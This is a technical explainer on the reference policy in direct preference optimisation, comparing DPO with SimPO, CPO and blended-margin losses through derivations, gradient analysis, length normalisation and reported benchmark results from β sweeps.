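# The reference policy in direct preference optimisation: fine-tuned model, fixed margin, or a blend

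## How the reference policy enters the loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example holds a prompt, a response that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a separate reward model on the same comparisons and then tunes the language model to score well under it. DPO uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning, but it keeps a second language model, the reference policy, whose parameters stay fixed. The loss compares the model being trained with this reference policy.

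Researchers disagree about what the reference policy should be. Usually it is a copy of the language model from before preference training. Some methods replace the copy with a constant, some mix the two, and others look for a better reference. The loss uses only one number from the reference for each pair of responses, which makes the disagreement easier to follow.

### From example answers to preference pairs

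A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every response $y$ that could follow a prompt $x$. Seen this way, as a probability distribution over responses, the model is a policy. It writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the probability of a whole response is a product over its tokens, and the logarithm of that probability is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

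No term in the sum is above zero, so long responses tend to have lower totals than short ones.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but answers questions poorly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to raise the probability of good example answers to prompts. Preference training starts from the resulting SFT model. In the original recipe, developers sample two responses to each prompt from the SFT model and ask people which they like better. Each comparison gives a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred ("winning") response and $y_l$ is the rejected ("losing") one.

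To learn from such choices one needs a model of how people make them. Nearly everyone in this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, which its two inventors published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference in reward:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

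Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

### The derivation

RLHF fits a reward model to the preference pairs and then looks for the policy that maximises

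$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalises the policy $\pi$ for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$; it is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The factor β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it: a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can lose its diversity and collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that in practice developers take the SFT model as the reference, so the penalty holds the policy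 near its starting point.

This objective has an exact solution. Put both terms under one average and divide by −β, which turns maximising into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum over all responses, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

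$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy $\pi$, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero at $\pi = \pi^*$, the best policy is $\pi^*$.

The best policy is the reference with each response's probability reweighted by exp(reward/β). Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With β = 10, the probabilities stay close to the reference, at 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. With β = 0.1, almost all the probability goes to the response with reward 2. If the reference gives a response zero probability, the best policy does too, whatever the reward.

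Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. This is where DPO departs from RLHF. Instead of going from a reward to its best policy, Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms and run the formula backwards, from a policy to the reward for which it would be best:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

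Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. Everything left is computable. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and ask which parameters θ make the recorded preferences most likely. The answer is to minimise, on average over the pairs,

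$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ is the implicit reward: β times the logarithm of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is high when the policy assigns the response a higher probability than the reference does.

Writing the reward in this implicit form loses no generality within the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference gives every response nonzero probability, any reward function can be put in this form by adding an amount that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. The proof works for any such reference, so the reference need not be the SFT model.

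In the original experiments, the dialogue dataset came without an SFT model, so Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses alone, aiming for a reference close to the distribution that had produced the data. For summarisation they had an SFT model, but the human preferences were about samples from a different SFT model with similar training.

The derivation also describes the optimum over all possible distributions when the preference probabilities are known. It does not show whether the KL penalty still applies after training on a finite set of pairs.

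### One loss, several offsets

The DPO loss contains four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference. Group them by model instead of by response. The policy margin $\Delta_\theta$ is the policy's log-probability for the preferred response minus its log-probability for the rejected one, and the reference margin $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference. Then

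$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \Delta_\theta - \beta \Delta_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The code in Rafailov and colleagues' appendix subtracts the reference margin from the policy margin, then multiplies the difference by β. The reference never changes during training, so $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a constant for each pair, which an engineer could compute once and store with the data.

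This suggests a general form,

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \cdot \text{policy margin} - \text{offset}\big),$$

in which DPO is the case where the offset equals $\beta \Delta_{\text{ref}}$. Researchers have since proposed many relatives of DPO, under the family name "direct alignment algorithms". *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) sets out a number of them in common notation. Some change the outer function or add further terms. The ones that matter for the dispute over the reference differ mainly in the offset.

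SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed, has no reference model. Its offset is a constant γ > 0, the target margin, the same for every pair. SimPO also divides each log-probability by the number of tokens in its response, so its policy margin is a difference of per-token averages:

$$m_\theta = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}.$$

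Here $|y|$ is the token count, and $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity under the reference. The SimPO loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta m_\theta - \gamma)$.

On paper SimPO looks like a break with DPO, since one method needs a second model and the other does not. An appendix to Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, makes the gap look much smaller. They put the reference back into SimPO's loss, dividing each policy probability by the reference probability as DPO does, and collect terms. The outcome is SimPO again, with the constant γ replaced by a margin that varies from pair to pair:

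$$\gamma' = \gamma + \beta\, m_{\text{ref}}.$$

Adding a reference model to SimPO is therefore equivalent to giving each pair its own target margin. When γ is zero, the loss is DPO with length-normalised margins. Developers use the combined form. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, describes a length-normalised loss that keeps the reference model and also subtracts a margin of 0.1. The loss has a second term that scores responses in absolute terms.

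*Rainbow PO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) uses a blend as the offset, weighting the reference margin by α and the constant by 1 − α. CPO, an earlier loss without a reference policy, has an offset of zero and adds a supervised term that keeps the preferred response probable.

| Loss | Policy margin | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\Delta_\theta$ | $\beta \Delta_{\text{ref}}$ |
| CPO (plus a supervised term) | $\Delta_\theta$ | 0 |
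| Length-normalised DPO | $m_\theta$ | $\beta m_{\text{ref}}$ |
| SimPO | $m_\theta$ | $\gamma$ |
| SimPO with a reference | $m_\theta$ | $\gamma + \beta m_{\text{ref}}$ |
| Fixed blend | $m_\theta$ | $\alpha \beta m_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\gamma$ |

The dispute over the reference policy is therefore about what to subtract from the policy margin, and whether that amount should depend on the preference pair.

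### What the offset does to the gradient

Training changes the parameters step by step along the gradient of the loss. For DPO the gradient on a single pair is

$$-\beta\; \underbrace{\sigma\big(\text{offset} - \beta \Delta_\theta\big)}_{\text{gradient weight}}\; \Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

The bracket gives the direction of the step, which makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The reference appears only in the gradient weight, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the pair's contribution to the gradient. The weight is near 1 when the scaled policy margin is far below the offset, one half when the two are equal, and near 0 when the margin is far above the offset. The losses with length-normalised margins have the same weight, with $m_\theta$ in place of $\Delta_\theta$.

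Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version of the method without the weighting can make the language model degenerate. With the weighting, a pair has little effect on training once its margin is well past the offset, but it always has some effect because σ never reaches zero.

DPO and SimPO weight pairs differently from the first step. At the start of DPO, the policy is usually identical to the reference, so $\Delta_\theta = \Delta_{\text{ref}}$ and every pair has a weight of one half, whether or not the model already ranks its two responses correctly. In SimPO, the initial weights depend on how the model ranks the responses. With β = 2 and γ = 1, a pair that the starting model ranks correctly by 0.2 per token has a weight of 0.65, and a pair it ranks incorrectly by the same amount has a weight of 0.80.

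The difference between DPO and a constant offset grows later in training. Suppose β = 0.1, two pairs have reference margins of +20 and −20, and the policy has reached the point where it assigns equal probability to the two responses in each pair. Under DPO, the first pair has a weight of 0.88 because the policy's margin has fallen from its starting value of +20. The second has a weight of only 0.12 because its margin has risen from −20, even though the policy still doesn't favour the better response. With a constant offset, both pairs would have the same weight, because the weight would depend only on the policy's current margin. Much of the debate over later methods is about which behaviour is preferable.

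### Length normalisation

SimPO needs per-token averages because a response's total log-probability falls as it gets longer. Suppose the policy's log-probability averages −0.5 per token on two responses. The total is −50 for a response of 100 tokens and −100 for one of 200. If the longer response is preferred, the policy margin is −50, even though the per-token averages are equal. Meng and colleagues point out that a loss on raw totals would force the model to inflate the probability of long sequences to make up such a deficit. With averages, $m_\theta$ is zero.

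DPO has less of this problem because the reference also gives the longer response a low total log-probability, and subtracting it removes most of the difference. Some of the problem remains, though. If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01, a response of 100 tokens gains 1 and a response of 400 tokens gains 4, so the same change per token widens the margin more when the preferred response is long. DPO-trained models have a known tendency to write long answers. Zhao and colleagues show that length normalisation multiplies each response's part of the gradient by $1/|y|$, which gives long sequences less weight. In their experiments, adding it to DPO shortened the trained model's answers by about a tenth.

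Normalisation also changes the scale of β. Differences between averages are far smaller than differences between totals, and a larger β compensates for this. In the best settings that Gupta and colleagues list, β is 0.01 throughout for DPO and 2.5 or 10 for SimPO. Comparing the two losses' β values therefore doesn't show which one keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

There is a theoretical cost as well. The DPO derivation works because $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses. Divide the inverted reward by the length of the response and it becomes

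$$\frac{r(x,y)}{|y|} = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{\beta \log Z(x)}{|y|}.$$

Subtracting within a pair now leaves something behind:

$$\beta \log Z(x)\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right).$$

This is zero only if the responses have the same length or $Z(x)$ happens to be 1. Length-normalised DPO simply omits it.

Shifting the rewards for each prompt until $Z(x) = 1$ does not repair this under length normalisation, because the shift changes the predicted preferences. Ordinary DPO in effect makes the same shift, but there it leaves preferences unchanged. With length normalisation, adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt raises the difference between the normalised rewards of a preferred 200-token response and a rejected 400-token one by 0.25.

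So length-normalised DPO seems to work, but it no longer solves the KL-penalised objective exactly. It may have other justifications. *DPO Unchained* (2025) argues that both length normalisation and constant margins fit into a broader framework built on theories of human choice. But the original derivation can only be used to defend the SFT reference in DPO without length normalisation.

### The usual test bed

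Much of the evidence on these losses comes from close variants of one experiment. The prompts come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with responses rated by an AI model. The language models have seven to nine billion parameters, and most are Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B or Gemma-2-9B.

Meng and colleagues use two setups. In the "base" setup, they fine-tune a pretrained model themselves on a public dialogue dataset, then run preference training on UltraFeedback's own pairs. In the "instruct" setup, they start from a developer's finished chat model, sample five new responses to each prompt, score them with a small reward model, and keep the best and the worst as the pair. They call the starting point the SFT model in both setups, though they concede that outsiders don't know whether the released chat models had already been through RLHF. The reference model in the instruct setup may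 therefore already have had a good deal of preference training.

Most of the comparisons use two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a stronger language model judges the answers. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and for each one GPT-4 Turbo compares the trained model's answer with one of its own and picks the better. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the main figure reported is usually the length-controlled win rate, which is the share of comparisons the trained model wins, corrected for length. Arena-Hard compares the trained model's answers to 500 technical problem-solving queries with those of an older GPT-4, and these papers don't correct the results for length. Some papers add MT-Bench, in which the judge grades answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, but it separates the methods poorly. In the Mistral instruct runs of Meng and colleagues, all nine training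 methods and the untrained starting model score between 6.2 and 6.6 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

These benchmarks are too imprecise to measure small differences well. Zhao and colleagues cite a figure of 68.5% for how often the AlpacaEval 2 judge agrees with people. Gupta and colleagues give a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points for raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and 95% intervals of about two points either side on Arena-Hard. Those figures cover only variation from the choice of questions, not from training the same model again with a different random seed. In the instruct setup, a reward model also picks the training pairs before GPT-4 Turbo grades the results, so human preferences enter only through whatever data was used to train those two models.

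## Keeping the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference

Most DPO training uses the SFT model as its reference, often by default. The configuration files behind *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) name no reference model, so the open-source training libraries, LLaMA-Factory and TRL, freeze a copy of the policy just before the first step and use that. The copy was the SFT model in runs that started with SFT, but some runs skipped SFT and used the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B as their reference. The convention is therefore to use whatever model preference training starts from, and there are good arguments for doing so.

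### Arguments for the starting model

The derivation of DPO works with almost any reference, so the case for the SFT model must rest on the purpose of the KL penalty. Preference data covers a tiny part of all possible text. Judges have compared readable answers with each other but not with a page of repeated commas, so the data contains almost no information about how bad the commas are. The SFT model fills this gap because it already gives such text a very low probability. For this reason, the 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues calls the reference an anchor.

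The best policy multiplies the reference probability by exp(reward/β), so the reference protects less against reward errors when β is small. Suppose a reward function wrongly scores a garbled string of 100 tokens 5 points above a good answer of the same length, and the SFT model's log-probability for the garbled string is lower by 2 per token, or 200 in total. With β = 0.1, the mistaken reward multiplies the odds of the garbled string by $e^{50}$ and the reference multiplies them by $e^{-200}$, so the good answer remains far more likely. With β = 0.01, the reward's factor is $e^{500}$, and the garbled string becomes more likely.

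This argument is strongest when the SFT model generated the responses in the preference data, because the data is then most informative about the responses to which the reference assigns high probability. In the popular UltraFeedback dataset, other language models wrote the responses. The SFT model is still a good model of fluent text, but the data may contain little information about the answers it would give.

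A second argument is that DPO credits the policy only for what it has changed. The log-probability of a response reflects many things besides quality. An answer that contains a rare chemical name is less probable than one that says "a chemical", even if the first is better. The SFT model charges the same price for the rare name, so subtracting its margin removes that price from the comparison. What remains is the margin gained over the reference,

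$$D = \Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}},$$

and the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta D)$. Length normalisation corrects for the number of tokens but not for how unusual they are. On the other hand, $D$ can be positive while the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability, which critics of the method count as a failure.

Keeping the reference fixed also keeps the objective fixed. Some developers run DPO in several rounds and use the policy from each round as the reference for the next. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy preferences distort the policy in one round, the next round uses the distorted policy as its baseline, and the errors can build up. A frozen SFT model can't pick up errors from the preference data, though it can have faults of its own.

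### Equal weights at the first step

When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, $D = 0$ for every pair. The loss is then log 2, about 0.693, for any β, and every pair, even a mislabelled one, starts with the gradient weight of one half described earlier.

One can defend this equal weighting as neutral. Before training, there is no evidence about which pairs the policy will learn easily, and equal weighting doesn't depend on the SFT model's own ranking being a good guide. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, see it as wasteful. They cite earlier research in which weighting training examples unequally improved results, and they argue that DPO gives examples nearly uniform weights early in training when the policy and reference start as the same model.

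How long the weights stay uniform depends on β. With β = 0.1, a pair whose margin has grown by 10 has a weight of 0.27. With β = 0.01, the same pair still has a weight of 0.48, and its margin must grow by 100 before the weight falls to 0.27. A small β therefore keeps the weights almost equal for much of training, and pairs continue to change the policy long after it has learned them.

### How strong the pull should be

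In the most direct study of the standard setup, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (July 2024), Liu, Liu and Cohan kept the SFT model as the reference and varied β. They used two public SFT models with 7 billion parameters. Their mistral-7b is Mistral 7B fine-tuned on the UltraChat dialogue dataset, and tulu-2-7b is Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on a mixture of instruction data. They used a smaller model, qwen2-1.5b, as a check.

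The preference data was the version of UltraFeedback with about 64,000 pairs. GPT-4 had scored four responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other three. Liu, Liu and Cohan note that training on such pairs is closer to copying stronger models than to learning from people. They trained for three epochs (passes through the data), saved a checkpoint every 500 steps and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

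| β | mistral-7b | tulu-2-7b | qwen2-1.5b |
|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 4.82 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 5.89 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 5.52 |
| 0.001 | – | – | degenerate |

The usual β at the time was 0.1. Zephyr and Tulu 2, two well-known open chat models, both used it, and the released models scored 13.42 and 9.20 on the same test. Liu and colleagues conclude that lowering β generally helps up to a point, after which performance drops steeply. For tulu-2-7b the best value was 0.02, and at 0.005 the model no longer produced usable text.

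The steep drop is the more secure of the two findings. A win rate near 15% on this benchmark has a sampling error of over a point, and the table has only one score for each setting. The gap between 16.06 and 16.25 is well within that error, and the gain from 14.03 to 16.25 is suggestive at best. Picking the best of five scores on the test itself also inflates the top result. Apart from another collapse, the results for qwen2-1.5b go up and down within a range of barely more than a point, so they add little. Still, all three models did best at a β of 0.02 or 0.01.

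Liu and colleagues then examined individual tokens to find the cause of the collapse. For each token in the vocabulary, they averaged the difference between the trained model's log-probability and the reference's on held-out pairs. Training generally lowered token probabilities, but a small share of tokens changed far more than the rest, and that share grew as β shrank. Some differences reached −10, which means those tokens became about 22,000 times less probable.

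The end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to finish its answer, lost the most probability among tokens that appeared at least 100 times. A model that rarely produces this token writes longer answers. The drop was larger at smaller β, where outputs were also generally longer.

The loss does not prevent this because it uses only log-probabilities summed over whole responses. Suppose the log-probability of a 200-token response falls by 10. The loss is the same whether each token's log-probability fell by 0.05 or a single token's fell by 10, though the second change could ruin the model's behaviour at that token. At best, keeping the SFT model as the reference limits the total change in a response's log-probability, and a small β allows that total to be large.

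### Taking the reference away

The same study includes a controlled test of whether DPO needs its reference at all. Liu and colleagues removed the reference margin from the loss and changed nothing else in its form, which leaves

$$-\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_\theta).$$

This loss has an offset of zero and no length normalisation. In theory, it corresponds to rewarding the policy for staying random instead of close to a reference. Liu and colleagues trained mistral-7b with it, tuning β separately for each loss.

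| Training | Win rate | Average output length | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (SFT model) | 7.57 | 205.0 | – |
| DPO | 16.25 | 359.4 | 0.01 |
| no reference | 12.84 | 744.5 | 100 |
| reference that doesn't see the prompt | 13.63 | 389.3 | 0.01 |

The model trained without the reference still improved on the SFT model, but its answers were twice as long as the DPO model's and it won fewer comparisons. Much of the extra length again comes from the end-of-sequence token. With DPO, the model learned to separate preferred from rejected responses by where they end, which produced a wide gap between the two in that token's log-probability. Without the reference, the gap was narrower, although the probabilities themselves were more extreme.

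The best β of 100 is surprisingly large next to DPO's 0.01. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger randomness bonus helps prevent degeneration. The gradient weight offers a simpler interpretation. At β = 100, a pair with a policy margin of −0.05 has a weight of 0.99, while one with a margin of +0.05 has a weight of 0.007. The loss pushes each pair until the preferred response is slightly more probable than the rejected one, then almost stops. Without a reference to hold the policy back, stopping early may be the best substitute.

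The last row of the table comes from an ingenious variant. Instead of asking how probable the response is given the prompt, the loss asks how probable the prompt is given the response. By Bayes' theorem,

$$p_\theta(x \mid y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, p(x)}{p(y)}.$$

Both responses share the prompt, so $p(x)$ cancels within the pair, leaving the DPO loss with $p(y)$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Liu and colleagues computed $p(y)$ with the SFT model, so this reference scores each response without conditioning on the prompt. Training with it kept outputs to 389.3 tokens, almost as short as with DPO. Much of the reference's effect on length therefore seems to require only an estimate of how probable the text is in general. The win rate was still 2.6 points below DPO's, so conditioning on the prompt may matter for quality, though a gap of that size from single runs is not conclusive.

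The experiment supports only the claim that DPO gives worse results when the reference is removed without a replacement. It doesn't cover methods such as SimPO, which replace the reference with something else.

One of these, ORPO, had looked better than DPO. It adds supervised training on the preferred responses to its preference loss, and its published result beat Zephyr's. Liu and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair to DPO because Zephyr used β = 0.1. In a comparable setting, ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2, above Zephyr's 13.42 but below the 16.25 that DPO reached at β = 0.01, so changing β reverses the ranking. The new ranking is also uncertain, because the ORPO score came from the public leaderboard, Liu and colleagues had searched for the best β for DPO, and a lead of 1.5 points is close to the sampling error. Still, the original result can't count as evidence against the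 reference policy.

### The two roles of β

These experiments treat β as the strength of the pull toward the reference. Kruzhilov argues in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (August 2026) that β also has a second role, and that the two are easy to confuse.

The first job is to set the preference scale. Suppose judges are noisy, so that the chance of preferring $y_w$ is $\sigma\big((r_w - r_l)/s\big)$, where a larger $s$ means noisier choices. Suppose also that the KL penalty has strength λ. The best policy then satisfies $r_w - r_l = \lambda D$, and the chance becomes $\sigma(\beta D)$ with

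$$\beta = \frac{\lambda}{s}.$$

The usual derivation sets $s = 1$, which makes β the strength of the penalty. In general, β is a ratio, and preference data alone can't separate its two parts. β determines how large a change in log-probability corresponds to a firm preference. A gained margin of 20 corresponds to 88% agreement among judges when β = 0.1, but the same agreement requires a gained margin of 200 when β = 0.01.

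The second job concerns the size of the training steps. The slope of the loss with respect to the gained margin is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial D} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta D),$$

which is exactly −β/2 at the first step. Under plain gradient descent, cutting β by a factor of ten therefore cuts the first step by a factor of ten as well. Kruzhilov measured the first gradients at four values of β between 0.0005 and 0.01, and their ratio to β was constant to within about 2%.

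The two jobs work against each other. A smaller β permits the policy to move further from the reference but also slows it down. To estimate the net effect, Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively stops when the slope falls below some tolerance τ. Solving $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta D) = \tau$ gives the margin at which this happens:

$$D^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau.$$

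If β is at or below 2τ, the slope is within the tolerance from the start and the policy hardly moves. As β increases beyond 2τ, the reachable margin rises to a peak near β = 4.6τ and then declines.

An experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, plain gradient descent and HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences, gave a curve of this shape. The KL divergence from the reference, per token, was 0.04 at β = 0.0005, 1.00 at β = 0.0025, 0.54 at β = 0.01 and 0.01 at β = 0.3. Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same curve, so the fit is a consistency check and not an independent prediction. The formula is also rough at low β. It predicts no movement at β = 0.001, but the divergence there was 0.35. Even so, the experiment shows that at a fixed learning rate, a smaller β doesn't always let the policy move further from the reference.

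The value of the loss is a poor guide too, because it depends only on the product $\beta D$. A gained margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and one of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313. Kruzhilov trained the Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback with these two values of β, doubling the learning rate for the smaller one. After six epochs the held-out losses were nearly identical, at 0.521 and 0.522, but the KL divergence was about three times as large in the run with β = 0.01. That run's length-controlled win rate was 48.6%, compared with 62.4% for the other. The judge was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters instead of GPT-4, so these rates aren't comparable with those of Liu and colleagues.

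The proposed remedy is to divide the loss by β and shift it so that it starts at zero:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1 + e^{-\beta D}}{2}.$$

The loss divided by β has slope $-\sigma(-\beta D)$, which is −1/2 at the first step for every β. It has the same minimum as the ordinary loss, but β now sets only the preference scale, and the learning rate alone sets the size of the first step. The divided loss also differs between some runs that have the same ordinary loss.

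It makes tuning easier to interpret but does not train a better model, and Kruzhilov doesn't claim that it should. With the learning rate rescaled to match, eight runs of each version on HelpSteer3 gave average win rates of 55.5% and 54.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This problem probably does not undermine the 2024 sweep much. Language-model training commonly uses AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients are, so a factor of β that multiplies every gradient cancels. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation is almost complete for β between 0.01 and 0.2, and in two AdamW runs it began to fail only around 0.00001 or below. With such an optimiser, sweeping β over the values Liu and colleagues tried would mostly change the preference scale, as they assumed. The problem matters more for plain gradient descent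 and for extremely small β.

### The SFT model as a ceiling

The main objection to the standard choice is that preference training is meant to improve on the SFT model, yet the loss penalises the policy for moving away from it. Liu and colleagues themselves say this may limit performance, and Pan and colleagues repeat the objection, arguing that the reference increasingly restricts the policy as training goes on.

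We can calculate how much the SFT model limits the best policy. Suppose the SFT model gives good answers to a prompt one time in a thousand, and a good answer earns 1 more point of reward than a bad one. With β = 0.2, the odds of a good answer rise by a factor of $e^5$, so the best policy gives good answers 13% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is $e^{10}$ and the share is 96%. The SFT model imposes an absolute limit only where it gives good answers zero probability. Otherwise the limit depends on β, so the natural reply to the objection is to make β smaller.

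Later experiments partly support the reply. Pan and colleagues searched seven values of β from 0.005 to 1 for DPO with an SFT reference, using newer models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The best value was 0.005 in both setups that started from their own SFT models, while the two that started from released chat models did best at 0.05 and 0.01. All four are below the old default of 0.1. Since 0.005 was the smallest value in the search, the optimum for the first two may be lower. But tulu-2-7b had collapsed at 0.005, so a β that works for one model may make another collapse.

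That sensitivity is the problem with the reply. The loss has only one β, so lowering it weakens the pull toward the SFT model's fluency as well as its mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that a more capable reference sometimes gave better results than the SFT reference at its best β, which suggests that tuning β does not fully remove the limit the SFT reference sets.

Pan and colleagues offer further evidence for a ceiling. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models for a second epoch with the same SFT reference, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.5 to 11.0 for one and fell from 36.3 to 35.2 for the other. They attribute this to the reference constraining the models too much. The result fits that explanation, but it would look the same if the models had already learned most of what they could from the data in the first epoch.

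Pan and colleagues' results also limit what we can conclude from Liu and colleagues' correction of the ORPO comparison. Pan and colleagues tuned DPO and SimPO with the same care. Starting from the released chat models, DPO scored slightly higher than SimPO, with 36.3 against 33.8 and 52.2 against 51.7. Starting from their own SFT models, DPO scored lower even at its best β, with 10.5 against 13.1 and 24.8 against 34.7. They suspect that differences in response length explain these losses. In the data for the two setups where DPO lost, the responses in a pair differed in length by an average of 47% of the longer one, compared with 30% and 22% in the other two setups. If they are right, DPO lost because it lacked length normalisation, which a developer can add while keeping the SFT reference.

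## Dropping the reference model and setting a fixed margin

During DPO training, the loss considers the policy's probabilities only relative to the reference model's, but after training the policy generates answers from its own probabilities alone. Critics call this the training-inference mismatch ("inference" means running a trained model), and it is the main argument for training without a reference.

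### The training-inference mismatch

Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy both measure the share of preference pairs a model has learned. Reward accuracy is the share for which the model's implicit reward is higher for the preferred response, which happens when the policy margin exceeds the reference margin. Ranking accuracy is the share for which the policy itself gives the preferred response the higher probability, so that $\Delta_\theta > 0$. DPO trains for reward accuracy, but generation depends on the policy's own probabilities.

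Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most of the public chat models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. On one dataset, the DPO versions of Zephyr and Tulu 2 both ranked only 42% of pairs correctly. When responses were scored by average log-probability per token instead of total log-probability, the figures were 54% and 53%, still close to guessing.

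DPO's own theory predicts much better rankings. If a share $p$ of judges prefer $y_w$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss has the margin

$$\Delta^* = \Delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With β = 0.1 and $p$ = 0.7, the second term is 8.5. A pair with a reference margin of −5 should therefore end at +3.5. A pair that starts at −20 should end at −11.5, so even perfect training leaves it in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues applied this formula to the same dataset, which records how judges split, and found that perfect training should give both models a ranking accuracy of about 99% at the median β they tried. That figure is inflated because the formula treats unanimous votes by a few judges as near-certain preferences, but it is still far above 42%.

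To see where training falls short, they ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and tracked 1,000 training pairs. Pythia's loss fell steadily, but when its loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model ranked wrongly at the start. It had mostly widened the margins of pairs already in the right order.

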